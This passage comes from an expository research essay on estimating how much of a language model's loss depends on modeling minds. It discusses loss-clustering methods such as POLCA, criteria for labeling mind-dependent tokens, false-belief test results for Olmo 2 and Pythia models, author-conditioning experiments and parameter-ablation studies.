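| Invented figures, in bits | Start | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the token | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Projected loss, direction A | 0 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
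| Projected loss, direction B | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The loss falls by exactly 1 bit between checkpoints, so it shows no sudden gain. But nearly all the progress along A comes before checkpoint 2, and nearly all the progress along B comes after. With twenty directions instead of two, each step could be much shorter and the total loss would still look smooth.

Clustering each direction separately also lets a token belong to several groups. Along A, this token would join the tokens that need only the first skill, and along B, those that need only the second. QDG assigns each token to only one cluster.

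A step in the projected loss is weaker evidence of a sudden gain in skill than it appears. The distance m is the same for every token because they all share one model. If training moves the model quickly along B between two checkpoints, every token whose loss slopes along B will show a step at that time, whether or not the tokens share a skill. The tokens differ only in their slopes and curvatures, so the clustering has to rely on those.

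### The arithmetic test

To test POLCA on a problem with known skills, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They followed its loss on 1,250 sums, whose answers contain 5,000 tokens, one per digit. Predicting each token requires the skill of adding at its position, and some tokens also require a carry. For example, the tens digit of 47 + 38 is 8 rather than 7 because the ones digits add up to more than 9.

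Clustering the plain loss curves substantially recovered the digit positions, because the model learns the positions at different times. It did not recover carrying, since even in the best cluster only 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry. With random digits, a carry into the hundreds place happens 49.5% of the time, so grouping all the hundreds digits would do almost as well.

In the best cluster from POLCA's 50 directions, 97.3% of the tokens involved a carry (a purity of 0.973). This cluster contained 73.6% of the carry tokens that HDBSCAN did not label as outliers. The table compares several ways of following the loss. Its last column gives the fraction of clusters with a sudden change after step 1,000, by which point the mean loss had levelled off.

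| What the researchers clustered | Best purity for carrying | Carry tokens in that cluster | Clusters with a late sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curves | 0.514 | 77.1% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 0.792 | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, no curvature correction | 0.948 | 76.7% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 73.6% | 35.5% |

The 0.973 figure somewhat overstates the method's performance. It is the best result out of many clusters, and the researchers could identify that cluster only because they knew which tokens involved a carry. They also chose the clustering settings and Hessian directions that worked best on this task. The second- and third-best directions gave 0.946 and 0.903, so the success doesn't depend on one lucky cluster. The comparison with Loss Change Allocation is less fair, because that version followed only the 50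 largest individual parameters, and one parameter out of 9 million can't affect the loss much.

Random directions did surprisingly well, with a purity of 0.902. Much of POLCA's advantage over plain loss curves must therefore come from splitting the loss along any set of directions, rather than from anything special about high-curvature ones. The Hessian directions were still much better at finding late changes.

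The published formula dates a change to the point where the curve bends upward most. When a loss falls, that point is the end of the drop, not its start, so anyone repeating the count of late changes should check how they are dated.

### The Wikipedia test

In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 tokens. They report 30 directions and removed four because the mean loss rose along them. (Their settings list one new direction every 750 steps in a run of 14,000 steps, which would give only 18 or 19.)

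Wikipedia text has no answer key like the list of carries, so the researchers labeled clusters automatically. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and the three before it. At each of the four positions, the label was the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster. The label counted as simple if it needed at most two tags, for example "a token after punctuation". Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten most typical passages in each cluster and refined the labels by hand.

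The clusters they describe follow grammatical patterns. One contains "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them, such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, ...". Along the same direction, a third cluster contains similar phrases that do not rename anything, such as items in a list, and its projected loss tends to rise when the second cluster's falls. Clustering the plain loss curves found only one simple pattern, the continuation of nouns made of several tokens.

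The result of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge because a direction needs only one cluster with a simple label to count, and Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how often a random group of tokens would get such a label. They also had no way to measure purity on this text.

The labels could hardly have identified a skill that involves minds. In the story about the keys, Ben moves "them to the shelf", and Anna looks for "them in the drawer". If each word is one token, both phrases have the same four tags (pronoun, preposition, article, noun), so the label would be the same even though only "drawer" depends on what Anna believes. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the labels miss many recognizable skills, and that the directions without a simple label probably contain others.

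Better labels would not help POLCA find rare skills, which QDG can also miss. The smallest cluster POLCA could form in this experiment had 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the sample. Under the quanta hypothesis, only the three most used quanta would matter on at least that share of tokens if the exponent is 0.083, and about the top six if it is 0.34.

### From clusters to bits

POLCA's estimates are in units of loss, so in principle a researcher could add them up to find how many bits a cluster of tokens gained along a direction. The sum over all directions should equal the total fall in loss. The published version doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only 50 directions in a space with 9 million dimensions. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect these directions to capture most of the movement in training but don't report what fraction of the change in loss they account for. This would be easy to check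 by adding up each token's projected losses and comparing the result with its actual change in loss.

The filtering makes the gap larger. For each direction, the procedure discards on average 47% of the tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in the Wikipedia experiment because their projected loss rises, and HDBSCAN then sets aside the outliers. Leaving out irrelevant tokens is reasonable for finding clean groups, but a sum over only the tokens that improved would overstate what the direction contributed, because a token whose loss rose by 0.3 bits along that direction is also part of the total.

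Larger models require more computation to find Hessian eigenvectors and more storage for frequent checkpoints. The Wikipedia experiment used a checkpoint every 200 steps, and fewer checkpoints would leave fewer points on each curve for the clustering to use. Random directions would require less computation but rarely revealed late changes in the arithmetic test.

Kangaslahti and colleagues call the ideal choice of directions an open question. A high-curvature direction may mix several concepts, just as a single parameter may. Directions that are not perpendicular might separate the concepts better, but the changes along them would overlap, so adding them up would count some bits twice.

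### Tokens that respond alike

Several recent methods group tokens by how their losses respond to small changes in the model, without following the model through training. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained network, keeping only changes that left its overall loss low, and recorded each copy's loss on every input. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together across the copies, the inputs probably depend on the same parameters.

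Adam and colleagues tested this on a small network, built like a language model, that had learned two unrelated tasks, addition and division modulo 97. The losses on inputs from different tasks varied almost independently, and the inputs fell into two clear clusters, plus a small one for zero divided by another number. In an image classifier, the same measure separated animals from objects and dogs from birds. Early checkpoints separated only broad categories, and finer groups appeared later in training. They did not test the method on text.

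*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies a related measure to Pythia models throughout training. It estimates how the loss on one token would change if another token had more weight in the training data. The paper sorts tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and repeated text, using pattern-matching rules, and averages the influence between classes. Repeated tokens began to improve predictions of one another about 128 steps into training, and the effect grew until about step 30,000, then declined. Opening and closing brackets also improved predictions of each other at first, but soon began to worsen them as the model learned to tell the two apart.

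In a small network that learned facts about animals and plants, the influence of some training examples reversed. Early on, more training on dogs improved predictions about sparrows, because the network was still learning what animals have in common. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same examples made those predictions worse. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the network without particular examples. The result suggests a further problem with POLCA's filter. If a direction helped a token for part of training but later hurt it more, the filter would discard the token, along with the evidence that the direction had once helped.

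Gordon and colleagues' clustering of attention-head responses belongs to the same family of methods. In another test, they replaced the low-loss copies of the model with copies altered by random noise. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and the method no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. This suggests that it matters whether the altered copies keep the loss low. These methods measure whether losses vary together, not how many bits the model saved by learning something, so they can help find groups of tokens but can't assign them a share of the loss.

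Besides the cluster of "will" and "must" from the previous section, Gordon and colleagues' full list includes two clusters that involve words for mental states. One contains "think" in the phrase "I think". The other contains "that" after verbs of belief, knowledge or observation, as in "she believes that". A model can predict both words from the one immediately before, without any information about what the person believes.

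## Deciding which tokens depend on modeling a mind

Clustering methods such as QDG and POLCA group tokens but don't label the groups, so a person or a tagging program has to decide what the tokens in each group have in common. Gordon and colleagues' cluster of "think" after "I" could count as a skill about minds, because the word names a mental act, or as a stock phrase, because "I" is enough to predict it. The clustering gives no reason to prefer either label. Someone has to set a criterion before counting any bits, and sensible criteria can differ severalfold in how much of the loss they include.

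### Four criteria applied to one passage

The main candidates, from narrow to broad, are:

- **Words for mental states.** A token counts if it is itself a word such as "believes", "afraid" or "wanted".
- **Dependence on a character.** A token counts if what someone in the text believes or wants affects which word is likely to come next.
- **Dependence on the writer.** A token counts if the writer's own beliefs, aims, knowledge or intended audience affect which word is likely to come next.
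- **Origin in human thought.** A token counts if people's thinking put into the text whatever regularity makes the token predictable.

The following invented theater review has five marked words, each of which we can treat as one token.

> Anna locks the letters in her desk. While she is out, Ben hides them in the piano. She still **believes** they are in the **desk** when the curtain **falls**, an hour later than it should. The ending is, I am **sorry** to say, **dull**.

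| Token | Invented loss, in bits | Mental-state word | Depends on a character | Depends on the writer | Origin in human thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes | 3.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| desk | 1.0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| falls | 0.1 | no | no | no | yes |
| sorry | 2.5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| dull | 5.0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Share of these 11.6 bits | | 47% | 34% | 65% | 100% |

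"Desk" is an ordinary noun, but if Anna had watched Ben, the likely word would have been "piano". "Sorry" names a feeling that no character has, and the reviewer uses it to soften a harsh opinion, which an attentive reader could anticipate from the complaint about the length. Almost any writer would put "falls" after "when the curtain".

The criteria are not nested, since "sorry" meets the narrowest one, the list of mental-state words, but not the next, dependence on a character. In this example, the list therefore accounts for more of the loss than dependence on a character does. The list is the easiest criterion to apply, since a program can do it, but it would miss "desk", the clearest case of a word that depends on a belief.

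Part of the labeled loss may be irreducible, as with any other grouping. Even a perfect model of this reviewer would spread its probability over "dull", "weak", "flat" and several other words, so the percentages in the last row are upper limits on how much loss modeling a mind could still remove on these tokens.

### Why the broadest criterion is no use for a share

Eric Michaud, who led the paper that introduced quanta, remarked in 2026 that the hypothesis concerns the minds that produced the text. This is easy to accept for the clusters he and his colleagues found. Text contains numbered sequences because people count, and line breaks at a fixed width because people chose to format it that way. Used as a criterion, the remark would count all of these clusters as depending on modeling a mind, while a narrow reading would count none, because a model can continue "1, 2, 3," without representing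 anything about the person who is counting.

Both readings can be right, because the broad one concerns where a regularity came from and the narrow one concerns what a model has to represent to use it. But only the narrow reading gives a share that can vary. People wrote nearly everything in a training corpus, or designed the programs that wrote the rest, so the broadest criterion puts the share close to 100% for every model, from a unigram predictor to the best in the world, and at every checkpoint.

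The writer criterion can also expand to cover every token, since the writer chose every word in the document. One way to limit it is to imagine two writers who could both have written the text so far but who differ in a belief, aim, area of knowledge or audience. The next token counts if the best prediction differs between them. A doctor might write "myocardial infarction" to a colleague and "heart attack" to the patient, so the first word of the term depends on the audience. After "myocardial", the next word is probably "infarction" for either audience, so it doesn't count.

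Some cases should be decided in advance. British spelling is evidence about the writer but not about the writer's beliefs or desires, so it should probably not count. People quoted in a news story can count as characters and the journalist as the writer. In a forum thread, each person is the writer of their own post and a character in the replies to it.

### A procedure for labeling

An analyst who has settled on a criterion could apply it as follows.

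1. Write the criterion as a question, with rulings on borderline cases, and choose a corpus and a model.
2. Record the model's loss on every token of some held-out text. Then draw tokens at random, with each token's chance proportional to its loss.
3. Show annotators the text before each chosen position and hide the token itself. Ask whether the next word depends on a mind in the sense of the criterion.
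4. Have at least two annotators work independently, and measure how well they agree.
5. At the positions they label as mind-dependent, check whether surface cues predict the word equally well.

Drawing tokens in proportion to their loss keeps annotators from spending most of their time on easy tokens. If token i has a loss of ℓᵢ and the losses sum to T, each draw picks that token with probability ℓᵢ/T. The chance of drawing a mind-dependent token is the sum of ℓᵢ/T over all such tokens, which is their share of the loss. If 60 of 1,000 draws are labeled mind-dependent, the estimate is 6%, with no further weighting.

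To estimate the improvement share, the analyst can instead draw tokens in proportion to the absolute difference between two models' losses. The larger model does worse on some tokens, so the analyst would count each drawn token that improved as one and each that got worse as minus one, then divide the total for labeled tokens by the total for all draws.

Hiding the token from annotators avoids the bias that affects any group defined by what came next. An annotator who sees "desk" will think of Anna's belief, but might not if the next word were the surprising "safe", even though the position depends on her belief in both cases. The vocabulary criterion can't avoid this bias because it depends on the word itself. Annotators also need as much earlier text as the model had, because a story may establish what a character knows many pages before it matters.

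Reading that much text for each token is slow, so language models are attractive annotators. But an annotating model may miss the same tokens as the model under study, particularly if both were trained on similar text. The analyst should therefore use a different, stronger model, have people label several hundred of the same positions, and mix in invented passages whose correct labels are known.

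Raw agreement is a poor measure when the label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 positions as mind-dependent, and 30 of these are the same. They agree on 960 positions, or 96%, but two people marking 5% of positions at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here gives (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The effect on the share is easier to see. If a position counts only when both annotators mark it, the estimate is 3%. If one mark is enough, it is 7%.

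### Surface cues that predict the same word

Even when annotators agree that a word depends on a character's belief, the model may have predicted it some other way. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens.

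Matching people's answers is different from matching how they arrive at them. A program that looks up products in a table gives the same results as one that multiplies, except for products missing from the table. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, so it is the same for both programs on problems both can solve. But the claim that some bits depend on modeling a mind is about how the model arrived at its predictions. To test it, the analyst has to compare the model with a predictor that uses only surface cues, and the result depends on how good that predictor is, much as the achieved share depends on the baseline.

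The simplest such predictor is the same model without the story in its input. If it favors "kitchen" after "Anne looks for her fork in the", the story was hardly needed to predict that word. Swapping the rooms, so that the fork starts in the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen, would show whether a model relies on where forks usually are.

A stricter control changes only what the character saw. In the theater review, "While she is out" could become "While she watches". If the model gives "desk" a probability of 0.60 in the original and 0.55 in the altered version, Anna's absence changed the prediction by only 0.13 bits. If the probability falls to 0.10, the change is 2.6 bits. (These figures are invented.)

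Controls can also be too demanding. In one test that Hu and colleagues discuss, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. Some models correctly predict that she will expect chocolate, but still predict it when the bag is transparent plastic. These models may be failing to track what she can see, or they might not connect transparency with seeing. People also do worse on such altered versions. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what else a test requires, adding control conditions for those requirements, and giving the same items to people.

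### What false-belief tests show about the word "thinks"

The best evidence on surface cues comes from false-belief tests. In the original test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised for children in the early 1980s, a boy's mother moves his chocolate while he is out. None of the three- and four-year-olds in their sample pointed to where he would look for it, while 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

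Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) a written false-belief test. It has 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, David puts wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is away or while he is watching. The last sentence is either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The versions also vary which place the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the first or the last place mentioned.

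The score for each passage is log₂(p(garage)/p(fridge)), which is the model's loss on "fridge" minus its loss on "garage". The score should be positive if David was away and negative if he was watching. A model that ignores what David saw gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets half of them right. Comparing the two cases is a much better control than using a single story, but the passages still differ in phrases such as "is gone" and "watches", which a model might link to an answer without representing David's knowledge.

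Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same 192 passages. Where a model's training data is public, they also checked whether the passages had leaked into it. Web crawls included several links to the files but not the passages themselves. The table gives their accuracy figures for four sizes of Olmo 2 at the end of pre-training. The last two rows, calculated from the others, show how many percentage points more often the model chose the original place when the character had not seen the move than when he had.

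| Accuracy, by model size in parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Did not see the move, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Effect of what he saw, "thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |
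| Effect of what he saw, "goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |

When the sentence contains "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model correctly names the garage in 94% of false-belief passages, but it also names the garage 81% of the time when David watched the wine go into the fridge. Most of its success comes from the word "thinks", which pushes the answer toward the original place whether or not David knows the wine was moved. Without "thinks", the model's false-belief score is only 54%, but its answers depend much more on what David saw. An analyst who used only false-belief passages would wrongly conclude that the model's answers depend more on David's knowledge when the sentence contains "thinks".

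Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the effect of "thinks" by editing a model's internal activations. In a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, they averaged the difference between activations on passages with "thinks" and on matching passages without it. For each scenario, they calculated this average from the other 11, to keep details of the tested scenario out of it. Adding the average difference to the activations on passages without "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had a false belief and lowered it when he had a true one. Subtracting it from the activations on true-belief passages with "thinks" raised accuracy.

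The cue reflects ordinary usage. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks that Bo went" hints that Alex may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also shifted people's answers toward the original place, and the effect in 613 participants was close to the median effect in the 41 models.

This makes it harder to choose between the criteria. A model that names the garage because of the word "thinks" is not tracking David, so the bits it saves fail the character criterion. But the hint exists because writers choose "thinks" or "knows" according to what they know, so the same bits arguably pass the writer criterion. A model can also learn the association from word patterns alone, without representing the writer.

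### A test with the other character

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* adds a harder control, which tests predictions about Marta's belief instead of David's. Marta moved the wine, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 still gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Its preference for "garage" was also stronger when David had missed the move, although David's knowledge has no bearing on Marta's.

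The same model could usually complete sentences about where an object was at the start or end of a story, and it learned to do this before it improved on the false-belief passages. It could also name the person who moved the object. But when asked who first put the object in its original place, it was biased toward the second character. A correct answer about David's belief should depend on knowing that David put the wine in the garage. The model's success with David may therefore come from several partly separate associations instead of one representation of who knows what.

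This means that a correct prediction at a position that depends on a character's belief is weak evidence that the model used the belief. Analysts can also use the Marta version to check model annotators, because a model that can't distinguish what the two characters know shouldn't label such positions.

### Size and amount of training

Only 14 of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested responded reliably to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models, all versions of the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one. In the table above, Olmo 2 instead does better at 32 billion parameters (73% on average) than at 13 billion (64%). This may be because Kouwenhoven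 and colleagues scored the last pre-training checkpoint and calculated the probability of a location word differently, but the reversal shows how much these scores depend on the details of the method.

*Developmental Trajectories* reports that size predicted better accuracy only in combination with a large amount of training text. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, about as many as the best Olmo 2, but it was trained on only 299 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 5 trillion for the Olmo 2 models. Averaged over its training, this Pythia model was right on 34% of the false-belief passages and 64% of the true-belief ones, so it tended to name the place where the object really was. The comparison of 41 models found no separate effect of training volume, but it used only finished models, whose training volumes differ mainly from family to family.

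The skill also develops much later than grammar. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Its accuracy fluctuated after that, and its score on false beliefs got worse. Pythia's training ended at about the point where Olmo 2 began to succeed.

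Late in the first stage of pre-training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose on false-belief passages without "thinks" while falling on true-belief passages with it. Part of this could be a general shift toward naming the original place, which would produce both changes. The change would count as learning to track what David knows only if the model's answers came to differ more between passages where he knows about the move and passages where he doesn't.

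These findings limit which models are worth testing for loss that depends on characters' beliefs. A small model, or an early checkpoint of a large one, has probably reduced its loss very little by modeling those beliefs, so its achieved share will be close to zero however many positions the annotators label. The results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Trott and colleagues left out closed state-of-the-art models, which they think might do better, because the developers don't disclose enough about training.

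### Why a test score is not a share of the loss

A model's score on a false-belief test, like a token's rank, doesn't determine the loss. A model that gives "garage" a probability of 0.02 and "fridge" 0.01 passes the test about David's belief, but its loss on "garage" is 5.6 bits.

The test also doesn't measure how often the skill matters. All 192 passages end at a position that depends on what a character knows, and nobody has measured how common such positions are in ordinary text. If tracking the character saved 1 bit at each one, the saving would be about 0.003% of a mean loss of 3.5 bits with one such position per 10,000 tokens, and about 0.3% with one per 100. The model's test score would be the same in both cases.

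## Changing what the model knows about the author and measuring the loss

Labeling mind-dependent tokens requires someone to judge each position. A researcher can instead change the information a model has about a writer or character, then measure the loss on the same text again. They can add information, such as the author's name or earlier writings, or disable the part of the model that seems to carry it. Both experiments measure a change in loss in bits, but that change does not by itself give the share of the loss that depends on minds.

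### What the author's identity is worth to an ideal predictor

Suppose a corpus contains reports about heart patients, half by doctors and half by journalists. At some point in each report, the next word is either "myocardial" (as in "myocardial infarction") or "heart" (as in "heart attack"). Doctors choose "myocardial" 90% of the time and journalists 10% of the time. An ideal predictor without information about the writer gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. With the writer's profession as input, it gives the likelier word a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is 0.47 bits. Information about the writer's profession therefore reduces the loss at this position by 0.53 bits.

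Suppose the predictor has also read the first page of the report, which makes it 95% sure of the profession. It then gives the more likely word a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

| Invented example | Mean loss, in bits |
|---|---|
| No information about the writer | 1.00 |
| First page read, profession 95% certain | 0.58 |
| Profession known | 0.47 |

Naming the profession now saves only 0.12 bits (0.115 before rounding). Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information:

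I(next token; author | context) = H(next token | context) − H(next token | context, author).

H is again the loss of an ideal predictor, so the formula gives the average number of bits that the author's identity adds once the predictor has the context. It leaves out the 0.42 bits that the predictor saved by inferring the profession, although those bits also depend on the writer. The better a model is at recognizing writers, the less it gains from being told who they are, and a model that recognized every writer perfectly would gain nothing.

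An author label also can't reduce an ideal predictor's total loss on a document by more than the information in the label itself. Picking out one of a million equally likely authors takes about 20 bits, so the label can reduce loss by up to 1 bit per token on a 20-token post, but only up to 0.02 bits per token on a 1,000-token article.

Real models are not ideal, so the measured difference has a second part:

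loss without author − loss with author = conditional mutual information + fall in reducible loss.

The second part can be positive or negative. A model trained without author labels may ignore them, in which case the measured difference will be zero however informative the labels are. A model that is slow to recognize an author from the text can gain more than the ceiling.

### Models that read the author's earlier writings

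Papers on personalized language models usually report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the mean loss in bits, so halving the perplexity lowers the mean loss by 1 bit per token.

An early example is *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012), which predicts the words of a scientific paper from the topics its authors have written about before. Knowing the author lowered perplexity when the model had seen only a few words of the paper. As it saw more, the advantage faded, and assuming that the paper would resemble the author's earlier work began to limit how well it could predict the words. For 102 papers with a single author, the researchers also compared perplexity given the true author with perplexity given other authors. This control is useful because any author label might help a little by making the predictions more specific.

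Milton King and Paul Cook compared several ways of adapting a model to one person in 2020. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) lists them as priming (putting some of the person's text in the context), interpolation (mixing the predictions of a general and a personal model) and fine-tuning (continuing training on the person's text). In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (2020), Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues gave each user a personal set of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Combining these with general embeddings lowered perplexity by 4.7%, or about 0.07 bits per token. Words in certain psychological categories varied more than others from user to user.

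Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) report a far larger gain in *Human Language Modeling*. Their model, HaRT, extends GPT-2 with a running summary of a person's earlier posts. It reads the posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and updates the summary after each block. They trained it on posts by 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users and tested it on 2,000 others. Its perplexity was 26.11, compared with 48.51 for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same collection. The difference is 0.89 bits per token, or 16% of the fine-tuned GPT-2's loss of 5.60 bits.

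The 0.89 bits shouldn't all be credited to knowledge of the author, because the GPT-2 model read each post on its own while HaRT had thousands of tokens of earlier text. Earlier posts reveal a person's habits and opinions, but also the platform, the events of that week and any phrases the person repeats word for word. A fair control would give the model the same amount of text from other people on the same platform. Perplexity fell considerably when the history used to train HaRT grew from two blocks to four, and fell further with eight, but this would be expected whether the gain came from knowing the author or from the other information in the posts. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) extends the approach to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, but assesses it on downstream tasks, whose scores don't convert into bits.

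### Labeling documents with their source

Nearly all web pages have an address, though most lack a usable author label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the rest. The loss did not include the domain itself. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally. A normally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

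However, training with domain labels did not improve the loss. Perplexity on validation text was 13.3 with labels in training and 13.2 without. Both figures appear to be for unlabeled text, so they don't measure how much a label helps when the model is given one.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial strings generated from grammars with five levels of rules and two sets of rules to choose from at each level, for 32 possible sources. On strings without labels, models trained with and without labels had nearly the same loss. On labeled strings, the models that had learned to use labels did substantially better. A full label, which identifies the source, carries 5 bits. Strings have between 32 and 243 symbols, so the label would save an ideal predictor at most 0.02 to 0.16 bits per symbol,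 depending on the string's length.

They also tried to read the source from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, models trained with detailed labels gave results no better than chance, while models trained without labels already carried some information about the source. Most of this gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols. Training with labels had made the models worse at inferring the source from a short context, even though half of their training strings had no label. Hiding author labels from a model trained on them may therefore lead to an overestimate of the labels' value, so the loss without labels should come from a model that never had them.

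A source label can also lower loss without the model learning about anyone's mind. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages with different labels. Full web addresses lowered training perplexity from the start, but educational quality scores and labels for a page's topic and format did not. A full address often contains words from the page's title, as in en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates, and a model could use those words without learning anything about the publisher. Gao and colleagues replaced the domains with random strings, which removes such words, and their model's test average was the same, 56.7. For test scores, at least, a model seems to need only a signal that certain documents belong together.

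### Replacing the context with another writer's text

To expose what a model has already inferred about a writer, a researcher would have to take that information away again. One design is to replace the earlier context with another writer's text on the same subject:

1. Find pairs of texts of the same kind on the same subject by different writers, such as two reviews of one play.
2. Choose a passage by writer A as the target.
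3. Measure the model's loss on the target after another text by A, after B's text, and after a patchwork of sentences on the subject by many writers.
4. Compare the losses token by token and at different distances from the start of the target.

Using a different text by A, instead of the opening of the same document, keeps names and facts in that opening from counting as knowledge of the writer. Matching subjects is also essential, because a subject alone can reveal a lot about an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, the title and abstract of each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher who work on the problem. At least one of the two was a co-author in 53% of cases, compared with 12% when the model saw only five keywords. Opus 5.5 did better with the full text. An abstract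 is also a sample of the authors' writing, so the 53% probably includes some recognition of style.

The patchwork is needed because B's text misleads the model about who is writing. In the heart report example, when a doctor wrote the report and the context makes the model 95% sure of that, the mean loss at that word is 0.48 bits. The loss is 1.00 bits with a neutral context and 2.57 bits with a context that makes the model 95% sure that the writer is a journalist. Swapping the doctor context for the journalist context therefore raises the loss by 2.1 bits, although recognizing the doctor saved only 0.52 bits.

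This experiment has been designed but not run. The closest published experiment, *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), changes the author in the training data rather than in the context. It trains one model per author and compares the model's loss on unseen text by that author with its loss on text by others. It then repeats this with only content words and with only function words. Separating the two kinds of words would also be useful in the proposed experiment, because a difference in loss on words such as "the" and "of" is hard to attribute to subject matter.

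### Disabling parameters tied to false-belief tests

If a model stores its ability to track beliefs in particular parameters, disabling them should raise the loss on tokens that depend on that ability. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such parameters in open models in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They used the average squared gradient to measure how sensitive the loss on answers to false-belief stories was to each parameter, and selected the most sensitive ones. They dropped any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, then replaced each remaining selected parameter with the average of the unselected ones in its matrix. This changed at most five parameters in every 100,000.

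The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* presented it as the discovery of a small, specialized subset of parameters for social reasoning. Wu and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so we can compare the two effects. The test score below is an average over eight kinds of story, including some in which the character's belief is true.

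| Model | Test score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Added loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 → 50.9 | 6.25 → 6.44 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 → 42.9 | 7.82 → 7.86 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.7 → 47.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 | 0.25 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 | −0.02 |

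Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal. But for Llama 3 8B, the added 0.28 bits is about a tenth of the model's loss on this text, which would be a very large share for belief tracking in Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.2 3B lost almost 8 points on the tests, while its loss rose by less than 0.01 bits. The added loss therefore can't measure how much of a model's loss depends on beliefs, unless that amount differs by a factor of nearly 40 between two related models.

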